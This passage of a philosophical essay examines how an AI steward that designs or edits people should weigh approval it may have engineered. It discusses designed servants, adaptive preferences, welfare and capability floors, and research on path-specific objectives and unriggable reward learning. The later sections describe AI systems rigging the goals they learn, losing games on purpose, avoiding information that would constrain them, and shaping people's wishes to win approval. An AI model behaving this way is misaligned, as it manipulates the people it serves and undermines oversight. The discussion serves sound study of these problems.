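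| Monk who chose to fast | Acceptable | Suspect, unless the chance to eat is enough | Acceptable |
| Sun Probe | Acceptable | Suspect | Acceptable |
| Content resident with friends and enough food | Acceptable | Probably acceptable | Acceptable |

The Content resident does best of all, although hers is the approval that an auditor has most reason to doubt.

### Servants who want to serve

The closest worked-out parallel to Content is a debate about whether anyone may design an artificial person who wants to be a servant. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defended the practice against a consensus that it would be a new form of slavery. Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that makes a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. Such a person could get as much pleasure from freshly folded laundry as a human gets from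 a fine meal.

Petersen's main argument is about duplicates. Suppose that over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection produces humans who like nothing more than making others happy. It would not be wrong to give birth to one of them, and nobody would think her less free because her desire evolved. The Person-o-Matic could make a molecule-for-molecule copy of her today. Petersen finds it hard to believe that she could be free and the copy not, when they differ only in how they came into existence. He suspects that people who object are thinking of brainwashing, in which someone already has contrary desires. A designed servant has none, and she can reflect on her desire to serve and perhaps reason herself out of acting on it, as Gandhi did with his desire for food.

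Petersen may be right that the copy and the woman who evolved are equally free, but their approval can still differ as evidence. If a steward made the copy so that somebody would approve of its plan, her approval is little evidence that the plan is good, while the other woman's might be stronger evidence. An auditor can therefore discount the copy's approval without treating her as less of a person.

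Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, agrees that designing a mind is different from overriding one. He imagines a professor who wants a gifted student to carry on his work and secretly gives her a mind-control pill that overrides her existing values. In another version, the student has no idea what career she wants. The professor gradually instils a love of philosophy in her, then steers her into graduate school by not mentioning other careers that would suit her. Chomanski thinks this is closer to programming a servant, because the professor gives her a preference where she had none. He still considers it wrong, but doesn't think the criminal law should punish it.

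Even if an auditor finds no earlier wish that the steward overrode, the steward may still have done something wrong. Chomanski argues that programmers who design servants act wrongly because their readiness to arrange another person's choices expresses the vice of manipulativeness. This could be true even if the servants are no worse off.

Whether a steward was manipulative is more useful for judging the steward than for deciding which wishes to discount. One steward might select placid embryos because placid people approve of more. Another might select the same embryos because they resist a disease, without knowing that they will also be placid. Only the first is manipulative, but in both cases the residents' approval is weak evidence that their habitat is good, because they would approve of almost any comfortable one.

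### What a contented servant lacks

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, considers the most favorable version of servitude. His servants want only to serve, but they are happy, free to leave, and have never had other desires. He argues that making them impairs their autonomy, meaning self-government in a broad sense. A servant wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and all her other desires depend on someone else's in the same way. Bales compares her to a wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. He thinks both lack self-respect, because neither gives her own agency the weight it deserves.

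Bales also objects to the origin of the servants' desires. He borrows a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele about two graduate students. Ann works hard and Beth doesn't, until the dean hypnotizes Beth so that her psychology matches Ann's in the relevant respects. Ann seems autonomous and Beth doesn't, so how they came to be this way must matter. Petersen could answer that Beth, unlike a designed servant, had earlier desires for the dean to replace. Bales therefore needs a test that also works for people who begin life with the desires in question, and he discusses two.

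Under the first test, which comes from Mele, a desire is objectionable if a creator implanted it so deeply that the person is practically unable to shed it. Humans may also be born with some desires they can't shed, such as the desire for warmth, but they can change many others. Bales prefers a second test, under which an outside influence is illegitimate if it shows a lack of respect for the person's agency, as when someone creates a person as a tool for satisfying the creator's own desires.

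These tests lead to different conclusions about Content. The residents want comfort and routine, not to please the steward, so their desires don't derive from anyone else's. Bales suspects that a creator can preserve a person's autonomy by choosing her goals with her flourishing in mind and leaving her substantial freedom to decide how to pursue them. A steward could sincerely claim to have done the first. Mele's test is harder to satisfy because it applies even when the implanted desires have nothing to do with service. If a Content resident can't shed her contentment and can change little else in her mind, the steward has compelled her to be content.

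Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, discusses Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. She is devoted to the girl she serves and ends her days content in a junkyard. Schwitzgebel argues that nobody should build a person like her, because she cannot value herself as an equal. In his view, a person should be inclined to reconsider the values her makers gave her and to rebel if someone oppresses her.

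Schwitzgebel does not object to modest ambitions. He describes Cam, who has cleaned up in a university cafeteria since graduating there in the 1980s, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle at weekends. Cam wants little, but he would insist on his own interests if someone tried to take the motorcycle. Schwitzgebel and Garza have argued that an artificial person would also need something like a long childhood, in which she could explore her values and perhaps reject those of her makers, before she could choose a modest life as Cam did.

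This standard gives an auditor a better way to tell Cam from a Content resident than asking them what they wish for, because Cam could have turned out differently. Schwitzgebel allows that a created person may come to many of her makers' conclusions, but says that nobody should guarantee this in advance. If a steward can predict before a resident's birth that she will reject nothing it teaches her, her childhood will lack the freedom that was supposed to make it valuable. But the standard can be too strict for humans. A woman from a close religious community may have grown up with no real prospect of leaving the faith, and an auditor should hesitate to dismiss her beliefs on that ground.

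A defender of Content could appeal to the non-identity problem, as Chomanski does when he doubts that designing servants harms them. Bales answers with the case of a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room. He may not harm her on balance, but he still overrides her choice. Schwitzgebel imagines parents who have a child only because they have agreed to kill it painlessly at nine and spend the money on other things. The child might prefer this life to none, but the parents still act wrongly. These cases show that being glad to exist doesn't excuse everything about how one was created, but they don't show that Content is wrong, because its residents face nothing as bad as an early death.

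### Consent that the process produced

Petersen and Bales discuss servants who begin life with the desire to serve. Bradley and Saad doubt that developers could make a safe and useful mind that way. Their example is Emma, an emulation based on brain scans of thousands of volunteers. A company trains her for millions of subjective years, erasing her memory and adjusting her mind whenever she makes a choice it doesn't like. At one stage she wants to leave the research center. By the end she holds the company's values deeply, they feel authentic to her, and training has made her averse to reflecting on them.

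Someone who meets Emma only after her release may think that she never wanted anything else, but an auditor who reads her training records would find wishes that the company removed. Elster's test might still not apply, because he distinguishes manipulation from adaptation, but the auditor could object to the removal itself. The same is true of the woman at the instruments if the steward ran trial versions of her before choosing the final edit. An auditor should therefore ask for every earlier version of a designed mind, including those that ran only briefly.

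The company might try to justify Emma's treatment by getting her consent. Bradley and Saad point out that the process that produces her consent has to begin before she can give it. The company also deceives her during training, so her consent isn't well informed. Even if it told her everything, they think engineered consent would need unusually strong evidence, because the treatment would normally do her severe harm and is mainly for the benefit of others. They compare this with medicine, where a doctor needs better evidence of consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having a routine procedure. Since training keeps changing Emma, her consent at one stage also doesn't show that she consents at the next.

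Jürgen Habermas raised a related problem about children whose parents choose their genes. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argues that parents may presume a future child's consent only when preventing an extreme evil that anyone could be expected to reject. This covers preventing a fatal disease but not selecting for musical talent, even if the child later loves music. An adolescent can challenge her upbringing and revise what it gave her, but she has nobody to argue with about a genetic program, and she can never exchange roles with the parents who chose it.

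Critics of Habermas can reply that a child with a talent for music is free to ignore it, and that she couldn't have argued with genes she got by chance either. His argument is stronger against a steward that selects wishes or temperaments, because those affect whether she will want to argue at all. But part of his case depends on parents being unable to rule out that the child will reject their aims, and a steward with enough control could rule that out. Even then, the relation would still be unequal, and there would still be a limit on what the steward may presume.

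Habermas's limit avoids the circularity because the presumption of consent doesn't depend on how this child turns out. A steward can't make placidity something anyone would have agreed to by producing people who are glad to be placid. But the limit doesn't support Open, which also shapes its residents' temperaments. And people disagree about which conditions anyone would reject as evils.

### People who know their own lives

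Disabled people have long objected when outsiders treat their satisfaction as a sign of faulty judgement. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed people with serious and persistent disabilities, and just over half rated their quality of life as good or excellent. They called this a paradox because most outsiders expect such lives to be bad. The lawyer Harriet McBryde Johnson, who used a wheelchair and had a muscle-wasting disease, wrote in 2003 that strangers would tell her they'd kill themselves if they had to live like her. She enjoyed her life and thought they were wrong about it.

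An outsider can always say that Johnson had adapted. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that this reasoning lets people dismiss almost any testimony from those whose lives they already think are bad. If the only reason for calling a wish adaptive is that disability makes life worse, the outsider has assumed what the testimony was supposed to help settle. Tests of content are especially prone to this mistake, because the auditor has to decide what a good life needs before listening to people who live differently.

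An auditor can accept Barnes's objection without accepting the Content residents' score. Many disabled people acquired their disability as adults and can compare the two lives. They also disagree with one another, and many who are happy with their bodies complain about inaccessible buildings and poor services. Nobody selected them because they would approve. For the Content residents, the auditor has evidence of how their approval arose, and that evidence doesn't depend on any opinion about placid lives. She should discount their approval only as far as the evidence supports, and she shouldn't use her own dislike of their lives to fill in for missing records.

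If a steward decides which wishes to discount because of their origin, it can use that power to silence complaints. Every wish has causes, and the steward will know more about those causes than anyone else. If the Driven residents demand more say in running the habitat, it could reply that they only want this because it brought them up to be ambitious. That would be true, but their demand might still be justified. A safer rule would let the steward discount approval that its own choices produced, but have someone else decide whether a complaint is justified.

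### Judging the plan and treating the person

Bales separates the ethics of creating a servant from how to treat one who already exists. A steward needs to do the same. The Content residents' approval may be poor evidence that it was right to choose Content, but they are the people who now live in the habitat. They give Open only 40, so they will be unhappy if the steward makes them live as Open residents would have. An auditor can criticize the choice of Content without recommending that anyone move them.

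When the steward is still choosing, a partial discount may achieve little. As under strong actualism, Content narrowly beats Open if present people and one generation of Content residents count equally. Open wins if the steward gives the residents' scores less than about 86 percent of full weight. But ten generations at a tenth of full weight count as much as one at full weight, so Content wins again. A steward that plans for centuries would have to give the residents' approval almost no weight for the discount to keep its effect. It would then choose almost entirely by present people's scores, and a plan like Heritage, which present people love and its residents would hate, could win. To avoid this, the steward could discount the residents' approval but still count their predicted complaints.

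Once the residents exist, their wishes about their own lives should regain their ordinary weight. The woman at the instruments wants to keep watching them. The steward should not cite her contentment as proof that the edit was right, but it would wrong her again if it switched the instruments off or edited her back without asking. It can tell her what it did, introduce her to other people and offer her other work, but it should accept a refusal.

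Wishing to create more people like oneself is different from wishing to keep one's own way of life. If Content residents ask the steward to make the next generation just as placid, they are asking it to choose a plan for other people, whose approval would be no better evidence than the residents' own. The steward can let the residents keep their way of life without treating their wish as sufficient reason to design the next generation the same way.

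We can respect someone's wishes without accepting every concession she is willing to make. Bradley and Saad think the company would exploit Emma even if it had designed her to work happily without pay, because it controls her and shaped her attitude to the work. If she later wanted something else, her earlier willingness would not entitle the company to keep her working on those terms.

Sun Probe is a harder case. Suppose its makers have built it but not yet launched it, and an auditor decides that they should never have made it. Launching it would destroy a person for some data, while stopping it would frustrate its deepest desire. The auditor could delay the launch and give it the years of exploration that Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend. If it still wanted to go, its makers would have been wrong to create that wish, but this would not settle whether the auditor should stop it.

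## Setting a floor of welfare or capability

A Content resident with friends and enough food passes most tests of where her wishes came from. The people who build a steward can avoid relying on such tests by setting a floor, a minimum of welfare or capability below which no created or altered person may fall, whatever that person wishes. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, whether or not the person wants to use it. If the floor requires that everyone be able to read, a plan that produces illiterate people fails, even if they are all glad they can't read.

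A floor breaks the circle because it doesn't depend on the approval of the people it protects. The steward can still change what its descendants want, but that won't make a failing plan pass. Editing minds more deeply won't weaken the case against the steward either. Whether the woman at the instruments is worse off than before depends on whether she is still the same person as the woman in the scan, but an auditor can find out what she is able to do without settling that question.

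### What creators owe the people they create

Defending a floor requires a reason to object to creating someone whose life would fall below it, even if that life would be worth living and she could not otherwise have existed. To supply one, some philosophers deny that harming a person always means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On a threshold account, an act harms a person if it leaves her below a fixed level, even if she would otherwise never have existed. Meyer and Roser (2009), in *Enough for the Future*, use this account to answer the non-identity problem and then argue for a sufficientarian threshold, which is based on whether people have enough rather than on whether they have equal shares.

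The floor must not depend on the population the steward produces. The philosopher Eduardo Rivera-López, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, places it at "some normal threshold of quality of life". If normal means normal for the habitat, a steward could lower the threshold by giving everyone less. Timmer points out in *Intergenerational justice and freedom from deprivation* that such a standard has to be valid for different generations, which makes it harder to defend than one for people living at the same time.

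Critics doubt that falling below a threshold is harm in any sense that matters. A surgeon who opens a patient's chest to repair her heart temporarily leaves her in a bad state, and an account of harm that ignores comparisons may have trouble distinguishing the surgeon from someone who opens a chest for no reason. Unruh (2024) reports that the philosopher Axel Gosseries rejects the threshold account as a solution to the non-identity problem.

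Bonnie Steinbock avoids this dispute by arguing that parents can wrong a child without harming it. In her view, they do so if its life falls short of a "decent minimum", which requires a reasonable promise of good things such as pleasure, learning and relationships. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, similarly appeal to parental responsibility because very few lives are so bad that existence itself counts as an injury. An auditor can likewise argue that a steward owes the people it creates more than Content gives them, without having to show that Content harms its residents.

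Matthew Hanser thinks a person can suffer harm without anyone having harmed her. On his view, Depletion may harm the people who live after it, while parents who conceive a child with a genetic disorder might not harm the child. If he is right, a steward that closes the habitat's schools harms the residents, but one that selects embryos with little aptitude for learning might not. A floor applies in both cases, so the steward can't avoid it by selecting embryos instead of closing schools.

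Seana Shiffrin argues that creating a person imposes burdens on her along with benefits, and she has no chance to refuse. Similarly, if a gold bar falls from the sky and hits you on the head, it harms you even if the gold more than makes up for the injury. In *Persons in Prospect*, Velleman explains Shiffrin's view as resting on an asymmetry between harm, which a person passively endures, and the most significant benefits, which she has chosen and worked for. So on this view, the unchosen benefits of existing don't simply cancel its burdens.

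This explains why a steward can't excuse every deprivation by pointing out that the person's life is worth living. It is less useful against Content. If a condition is harmful because people undergo it unwillingly, a steward can make it harmless by designing people who don't mind it. Those people had no chance to refuse, but neither did the Open residents. Applied consistently, that objection would count against creating anyone.

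Velleman denies that creating a person can either benefit or harm her, and bases the creator's duty on respect. He describes human life as a predicament because a child, unlike a cat, is born without most of the abilities it needs. It has to acquire them through years of practice and will suffer if it fails. Someone who pushes a child into the deep end of a swimming pool has a special duty to get it out. Velleman thinks parents have a similar duty to help the child they have put in this predicament, and that the child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances. *Wrongful Life* gives a short argument for such rights: if I know that a future child will be unable to enjoy something she has a right to, and I create her anyway, I violate that right.

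Parfit suggested that people who are glad to exist might waive rights like these. Velleman answers that the son of a fourteen-year-old mother can be glad he was born and still tell her she was wrong to have a child then. He compares this to someone promising to help with a risky project, knowing he will break the promise. The other person may end up glad to have started the project, but that doesn't excuse the false promise.

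Velleman expects the son to complain once he sees that other children had a better start. A Content resident may never complain, however many other lives she sees. But if her silence waived the right, the right would not protect anyone from a steward that could design people not to complain.

A steward might also try to remove the predicament by making people who, like cats, are born ready for everything that will satisfy them, and so need little help. Velleman thinks creators should avoid lives that are already truncated in ways that keep a person from developing fully. His standard still gives a reason to object if the steward has made residents easy to satisfy by leaving out most of what people can learn to do.

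Appealing to rights at birth can also condemn too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an enslaved couple who cannot escape. Any child they have will be a slave, so having a child would violate its rights, yet it seems implausible that they would be acting wrongly. A floor for stewards can avoid this result by applying only when the steward could have created people who reached it. These can be different people from the ones it did create. If they had to be the same people, the non-identity problem would return.

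### Felt welfare or capability

A floor of felt welfare would require that everyone's life feel good enough to the person living it. This would rule out some plans that a capability floor would allow, such as one that gave the Driven residents plenty of opportunities but made them miserable with ambition. However, a steward that edits minds can lift people above the welfare floor without improving their circumstances.

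Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, argues that people have claims that are partly independent of their preferences. She lists ten capabilities that a life worthy of human dignity requires. She holds that a society that doesn't guarantee all ten to every citizen, up to an appropriate threshold, is not fully just, however rich it is. Legal rights are not enough to secure these capabilities. For example, women in many countries have a legal right to take part in politics but lack the capability because they may face violence if they leave the house.

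A steward can meet such a floor without telling anyone how to live, since a Content resident who is able to change jobs can still keep the one she has.

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) applies the capability approach to an economy in which AI can do much of the intellectual work. Both Ruan and *Positive Alignment* (2026) treat preferences alone as an inadequate standard. Ruan instead measures the value of a system or institution by how much it adds to people's lasting capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it.

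Ruan still counts people's reports of how they feel as evidence, but doesn't let gains in one area make up for a fall below the floor in another. A large gain in convenient entertainment, for example, should not automatically offset the loss of a community's basic health or autonomy. The paper gives no figures for the floors and leaves formal measurement for later, so an auditor would have to decide how much of each capability is enough.

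Capability is also harder to measure than mood, because the auditor has to assess opportunities that people don't take. If no Content resident ever applies to train as a pilot, the records won't show whether one could. The auditor would have to check that the flight school has places and teachers, and perhaps ask a few volunteers to try the course.

A floor may be less contentious if it contains what almost any set of goals needs to succeed. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes on this basis that AI systems should be accurate, honest, competent and governed by predictable rules, whatever people want. Under this proposal, an AI that concluded that an idealized humanity would welcome some kindly deception would still have to be honest. Similar reasoning could support including health, literacy and freedom of movement, which help with most aims.

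This justification weakens when the steward chooses people's aims. Someone who wants only to sit in one room and watch instruments needs very little freedom of movement. Nussbaum's appeal to dignity can still provide a reason against confining her, though people disagree more about what dignity requires than about what is useful.

### Adapting the list to other minds

Nussbaum wrote her list for humans, and several items assume a human body. Ruan's theory also begins with humans and the planet, and would need explicit revision if there were credible evidence of sentient AI. A floor for uploads could keep the purpose of each item while changing what the steward must provide. Sen similarly observed that a person in a wheelchair needs more resources than others to get around equally well.

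| Nussbaum's capability | What it covers for a human | Possible counterpart for an upload |
|---|---|---|
| Life | A life of normal length | No deletion or indefinite pause against her will |
| Bodily health | Good health, food and shelter | Reliable hardware and uncorrupted memory |
| Bodily integrity | Free movement and safety from assault | Freedom to change machines, and no edits without permission |
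| Senses, imagination and thought | Education and free expression | The same, with information that the steward has not filtered |
| Emotions | Love, grief and justified anger | The same, with none of them edited out |
| Practical reason | Forming a view of the good and planning one's life | The same, including the ability to question designed wishes |
| Affiliation | Living with others, and self-respect | Company that runs at a compatible speed |
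| Other species | Living in relation to animals and nature | Access to the natural world through sensors |
| Play | Laughter and recreation | The same |
| Control over one's environment | Political participation, property and work | A vote, and a secure claim to the hardware she runs on |

The first row shows how much translation can change a guarantee. An upload has no normal lifespan, so a promise never to delete her against her will could commit the steward to running her forever. Doing this for five thousand copied engineers might leave too little hardware for anyone else. The makers could guarantee a minimum span instead, but they would have to choose its length without a life expectancy for uploads to guide them.

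A fixed level of ability may also stop being enough once many people are enhanced. If most citizens can read a thousand pages a minute, someone with ordinary eyesight and a good education may be unable to follow a public debate. A floor that guarantees literacy would not help her, but one that guarantees effective participation in politics would require the steward to provide summaries, slow down debates or offer her enhancement.

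The steward will often have an argument for dropping an item from the floor. It could say that minds with reliable backups have nobody to grieve for, or that residents without curiosity don't need an education. If it may drop anything a mind doesn't miss, it can get around the floor by designing minds that miss less. Food can come off an upload's list because eating does nothing for her, but education should stay on the list even for people without curiosity, since they could still use it to understand a contract or find out that the steward was lying.

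### The ability to refuse

Two items on Nussbaum's list, practical reason and control over one's environment, come close to an ability to judge the steward's plan. Ruan's account of value is more explicit. It includes people's understanding of relevant consequences and their ability to refuse, leave, or revise their aims. The makers could therefore add an item requiring that residents be able to understand and reject the plan that produced them.

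That would take more than giving the woman at the instruments permission to leave. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum describes an essential capability as "internal formation with external possibility". Permission gives the woman the external possibility. She may also have the internal formation, if she knows what life elsewhere is like and simply prefers the instruments. But if the edit left her unable to take any reason for leaving seriously, she lacks the capability even though nobody is stopping her.

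An auditor could look for this by asking residents about plainly bad plans. The residents would presumably reject a habitat with poisoned water, since even placid people dislike being ill. A harder test would be to describe a comfortable habitat where the steward secretly reads everyone's letters or decides who may marry. If they approve of that too, or cannot see why anyone would mind, their approval of Content means little.

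If the floor included the ability to refuse, residents' approval would be better evidence that a plan is good, because the steward could no longer count on getting approval whether the plan was good or bad. Suppose half of the plans are good, and residents who are able to refuse approve of 98 percent of the good plans and 49 percent of the bad ones. Their approval would then raise the probability that a plan is good from one half to two thirds. Residents also need true information about the plan, so the steward would have to meet something like the honesty requirement in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*.

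A serious objection to requiring this of every resident is that small children and some people with severe intellectual disabilities can't understand such a plan. A steward that took the requirement literally might try to prevent disabled people from being born. The makers could instead forbid the steward from removing the ability or deliberately designing people without it, and appoint advocates for residents who lack it for other reasons. The auditor can check most of the other items by looking only at how people live, but for this one would also need to know what the steward had done.

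### Two floors in the habitat

Suppose the makers set a floor for felt welfare in the habitat and another for capability, each at 50 out of 100. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity everyone under a plan has the same scores.

| Measure | Open | Content | Driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt welfare | 70 | 95 | 55 |
| Capability | 70 | 45 | 85 |

All three plans pass the welfare floor, and Content passes by the widest margin. But Content falls 5 points short of the capability floor, so the steward must reject it, even though its residents would give it an approval score of 98. If the steward then chooses the remaining plan with the highest self-approval, it picks Open, which scores 75 to the other plan's 65. With only the welfare floor, it would have chosen Content.

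People in a real population would differ, and a floor protects each of them separately. Open would fail to meet the floor if fifty of its residents had a capability of 30, even if the average were 70.

The steward can get around this result with a small change. Suppose it adds an evening school and one more line of work to Content, which raises capability to 51 and lowers self-approval to 97. The revised plan passes both floors. If the steward then chooses among the passing plans by approval, revised Content beats Open by 97 to 75. The floor has made the residents' lives a little better, but the choice still depends on approval that the plan itself produced.

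A steward that wants approval will tend to give people only as much capability as the floor requires, at least when people with fewer opportunities are easier to please. It may also provide less of whichever capability matters most to its own position. If the figure of 51 is an average over Nussbaum's ten items, it could come from scores of 60 on eight of them, 30 on a ninth and 0 on political control. Applying the floor to each item separately prevents this, and fits both Nussbaum's demand for all ten and Ruan's refusal to let gains offset losses.

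The makers could also raise the floors. With both at 60, revised Content fails on capability, Driven fails on felt welfare, and only Open passes. The example's only support for 60 as the right level is that it selects Open, which looks like a good result. If the capability floor were 75 and the welfare floor stayed at 50, only Driven would pass.

The steward could respond to a higher floor by revising Content again. The first revision raised capability by 6 points and lowered approval by 1. At that rate, a version of Content with a capability of 100 would still have a self-approval of about 89, and it would win. But its residents would then have more real opportunities than anyone in Open, and much of the case against the plan would no longer apply. The rate also might not hold. The malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh demanded more after they learned what they were missing, and Content residents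 with a good education might do the same.

### Choosing among the plans that pass

A floor does not rank the plans above it, so the steward needs a second rule. The table compares several such rules, assuming that revised Content has the same felt welfare as the original and that present people still score it 20.

| Ranking rule | Open | Revised Content | Driven | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-approval | 75 | 97 | 65 | Revised Content |
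| Felt welfare | 70 | 95 | 55 | Revised Content |
| Capability | 70 | 51 | 85 | Driven |
| Felt welfare plus capability | 140 | 146 | 140 | Revised Content |
| Lower of felt welfare and capability | 70 | 51 | 55 | Open |
| Present people's approval | 70 | 20 | 50 | Open |

Velleman goes beyond a floor. He starts from the claim that a child must have a good enough start, but concludes that people ought to have the children to whom they can give the best start. A steward that followed this rule and measured a good start by capability alone would choose Driven, whose residents feel worse than those of either other plan.

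Ranking plans by the lower of their two scores seems the most promising rule for a steward. Under this rule, the steward gains nothing by making contented people happier, because Content's lower score is for capability. The steward also has a reason to help the Driven residents enjoy their many opportunities. But the rule treats a point of felt welfare and a point of capability as equally important. If the makers had set the capability scale so that revised Content scored 75 on it and the other plans kept their scores, revised Content would win by 75 to 70. The makers should therefore settle the scales before anyone knows which plans the steward will propose.

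A steward also needs a rule for losses above the floor. If its treatment lowers a living Driven resident's capability from 85 to 55, she is still above 50, but she has clearly lost something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* favor a disjunctive account of harm, in which an act can harm someone by leaving her below a threshold or, when the non-identity problem does not arise, by making her worse off. An auditor can use the floor for people the steward creates, and both standards for people it alters.

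Neither standard settles how many people to create. A habitat whose residents are all at 70 passes whether it has 1,000 residents or 5,000. An empty habitat also passes, because nobody in it is below the floor. A strict floor may even favor an empty habitat. Suppose each resident has a one in a thousand chance of falling below the floor through an accident the steward can't prevent. If the accidents are independent, the chance that nobody falls below is about 37 percent with 1,000 residents and less than 1 percent with 5,000.

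John Stuart Mill's version of a floor avoids this by referring to prospects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, he held that nobody should create a person who would lack "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence". A steward could apply this by guaranteeing each resident a good prospect at the start and prompt help if she later falls below the floor. This guarantee allows for some bad luck, and the makers would have to specify how much. The floor still gives no reason to prefer creating 5,000 good lives to creating 1,000 or none.

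### Who writes and revises the list

The makers have to choose what goes on the list, and their choice can't be neutral. Velleman thinks an adequate start in life includes knowing one's biological parents and growing up with them. He admits that he can't derive this from moral principles and relies on what he takes to be universal common sense. If the makers adopted his standard unchanged, every mind designed from scratch would fail it. Their decision to keep or remove this requirement could depend on whether they want such minds to exist.

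Nussbaum calls her list tentative and revisable, and expects each society to specify its items in more detail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports that some philosophers have treated it as definitive, but Sen holds that any list should stay open to revision. This disagreement matters more when a steward governs for centuries. If nobody can change the list, the founders' mistakes will bind people they never met, much as Heritage would. If the residents can change it, Content residents may vote to remove education because they don't miss it, and a steward that finds education expensive has a reason to produce people who will vote that way.

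Ruan would require an open procedure in which the people affected take part, can contest decisions and have access to independent review. These safeguards should catch a steward that misreports the vote, but they would not stop Content residents who sincerely and openly decide to lower the floor.

The makers could let residents add items to the floor freely but make it much harder to remove them. Removal might require a reason that does not mention what the residents happen to want, such as evidence that uploads gain nothing from food. Ambitious residents could abuse the freedom to add. Driven residents, for example, might keep raising the requirements until no plan could meet them with the available resources, so additions also need a check on the resources they require. Mistaken additions are still easier to correct than mistaken removals. An unnecessary item mostly wastes resources, and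 people who notice the waste can argue for removing it, but if residents wrongly remove education, the next generation may not know enough to ask for it back.

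## Limiting how far the steward shapes people

A floor leaves a steward free to shape people's wishes in any way that keeps those people above the minimum. The steward's makers could instead try to reduce its influence, either by training it so that it gains nothing from changing what people want or by leaving decisions about birth and enhancement to other people. Neither approach requires anyone to judge which wishes are good. But the makers need a baseline, the course of events against which to measure the steward's influence, and it is hard to find one that isn't already a choice about who should exist.

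### No credit for changed wishes

The technical approach began with much simpler systems. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train the system on a path-specific objective, which leaves out any effect of an action that runs through the delicate part, so designers don't have to write a reward for the right beliefs. Each action is scored by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have after some default action.

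In their two-step example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is too slow and earns a reward of only 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the designers treat the person's position as delicate and score every action as if the person were still on the path. The short way then scores 0 whether or not the robot pushes the person, so the robot takes the long way.

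A steward could face two similar steps in the habitat, first bringing up the residents and then deciding how to run the place, with their approval as its reward. An ordinary steward would raise placid people and run the habitat as Content, for a reward of 98. Suppose instead that the steward's makers treat wishes as delicate and make an Open upbringing the default. The steward must then score each way of running the habitat by the wishes that Open residents would have had, which gives 75 for Open, 25 for Content and 60 for Driven. It gains nothing by raising placid people, and it runs the habitat as Open.

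The objective removes one reason for the steward to change people's wishes, but it doesn't give the steward a reason to leave them alone. If the person on the path happens to fall into the river, the robot takes the short route. A robot that makes a random move one time in ten will sometimes push the person in by accident and then benefit from it. A steward could benefit in the same way if it housed everyone in dense cities to save energy and they lost interest in farms, because its next decision about land would start from their new wishes.

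Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, meaning that side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be bad. Their simulation of a system recommending articles does not meet this condition. The system gradually pushed users toward more predictable tastes, and the new objective reduced this drift while keeping the recommendations about as accurate. But even a system that recommended articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Children probably do too, so a steward's schools would change what pupils want even if the steward had no interest in doing so.

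The makers also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If wishes are delicate, the steward gets no credit for a programme like the one in Andhra Pradesh, to the extent that it worked by leading malnourished women to want more. If the identity of future people is delicate too, the steward gets credit for Parfit's programme of treating pregnant women but not for his programme of advising women to delay conception, although Parfit judged the two equally worthwhile.

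### Goals the system cannot steer

A steward that learns its goal from people can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will adopt whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask its mother even if doing so loses it 1 point, because it ends up with 9 points instead of 1. Yet by either goal, asking its father would have been better, because it would have avoided that loss.

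Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning rule should have:

- A rule is *unriggable* if the system's actions make no difference to the goal it can expect to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes.
- A rule is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the system can discover but not change.

Suppose the child knows that its parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor. Its rule is then uninfluenceable, because asking either parent only reveals the answer. Every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable, but an unriggable rule can still go wrong. In another example, a chess program's goal is to win, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals so that it will earn its reward by losing. White's victory is still the goal half the time, so the rule is unriggable, but the program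 will swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

A system may also avoid learning its goal. Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small simulated world where both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The system gave the two careers equal weight until it asked, so it never asked and went straight for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9. The result was worth −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it, while becoming a doctor would have been worth 0.9. A steward would have a similar reason to postpone a survey that it expected to make its work harder.

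Designers can make any learning rule uninfluenceable by defining it in terms of what would have happened without the system. If they tell the system to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If they tell it to pursue the goal that someone would have written had it never been switched on, writing a goal itself doesn't change the one it must pursue. Farquhar and colleagues later showed that this method is a special case of a path-specific objective.

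A steward could follow the wishes people would have had if nobody had switched it on, which is a version of the natural shifts reward that Carroll and colleagues describe. After two centuries, the steward would have changed which people were born, so it would be ruling them by the wishes of a population that never existed.

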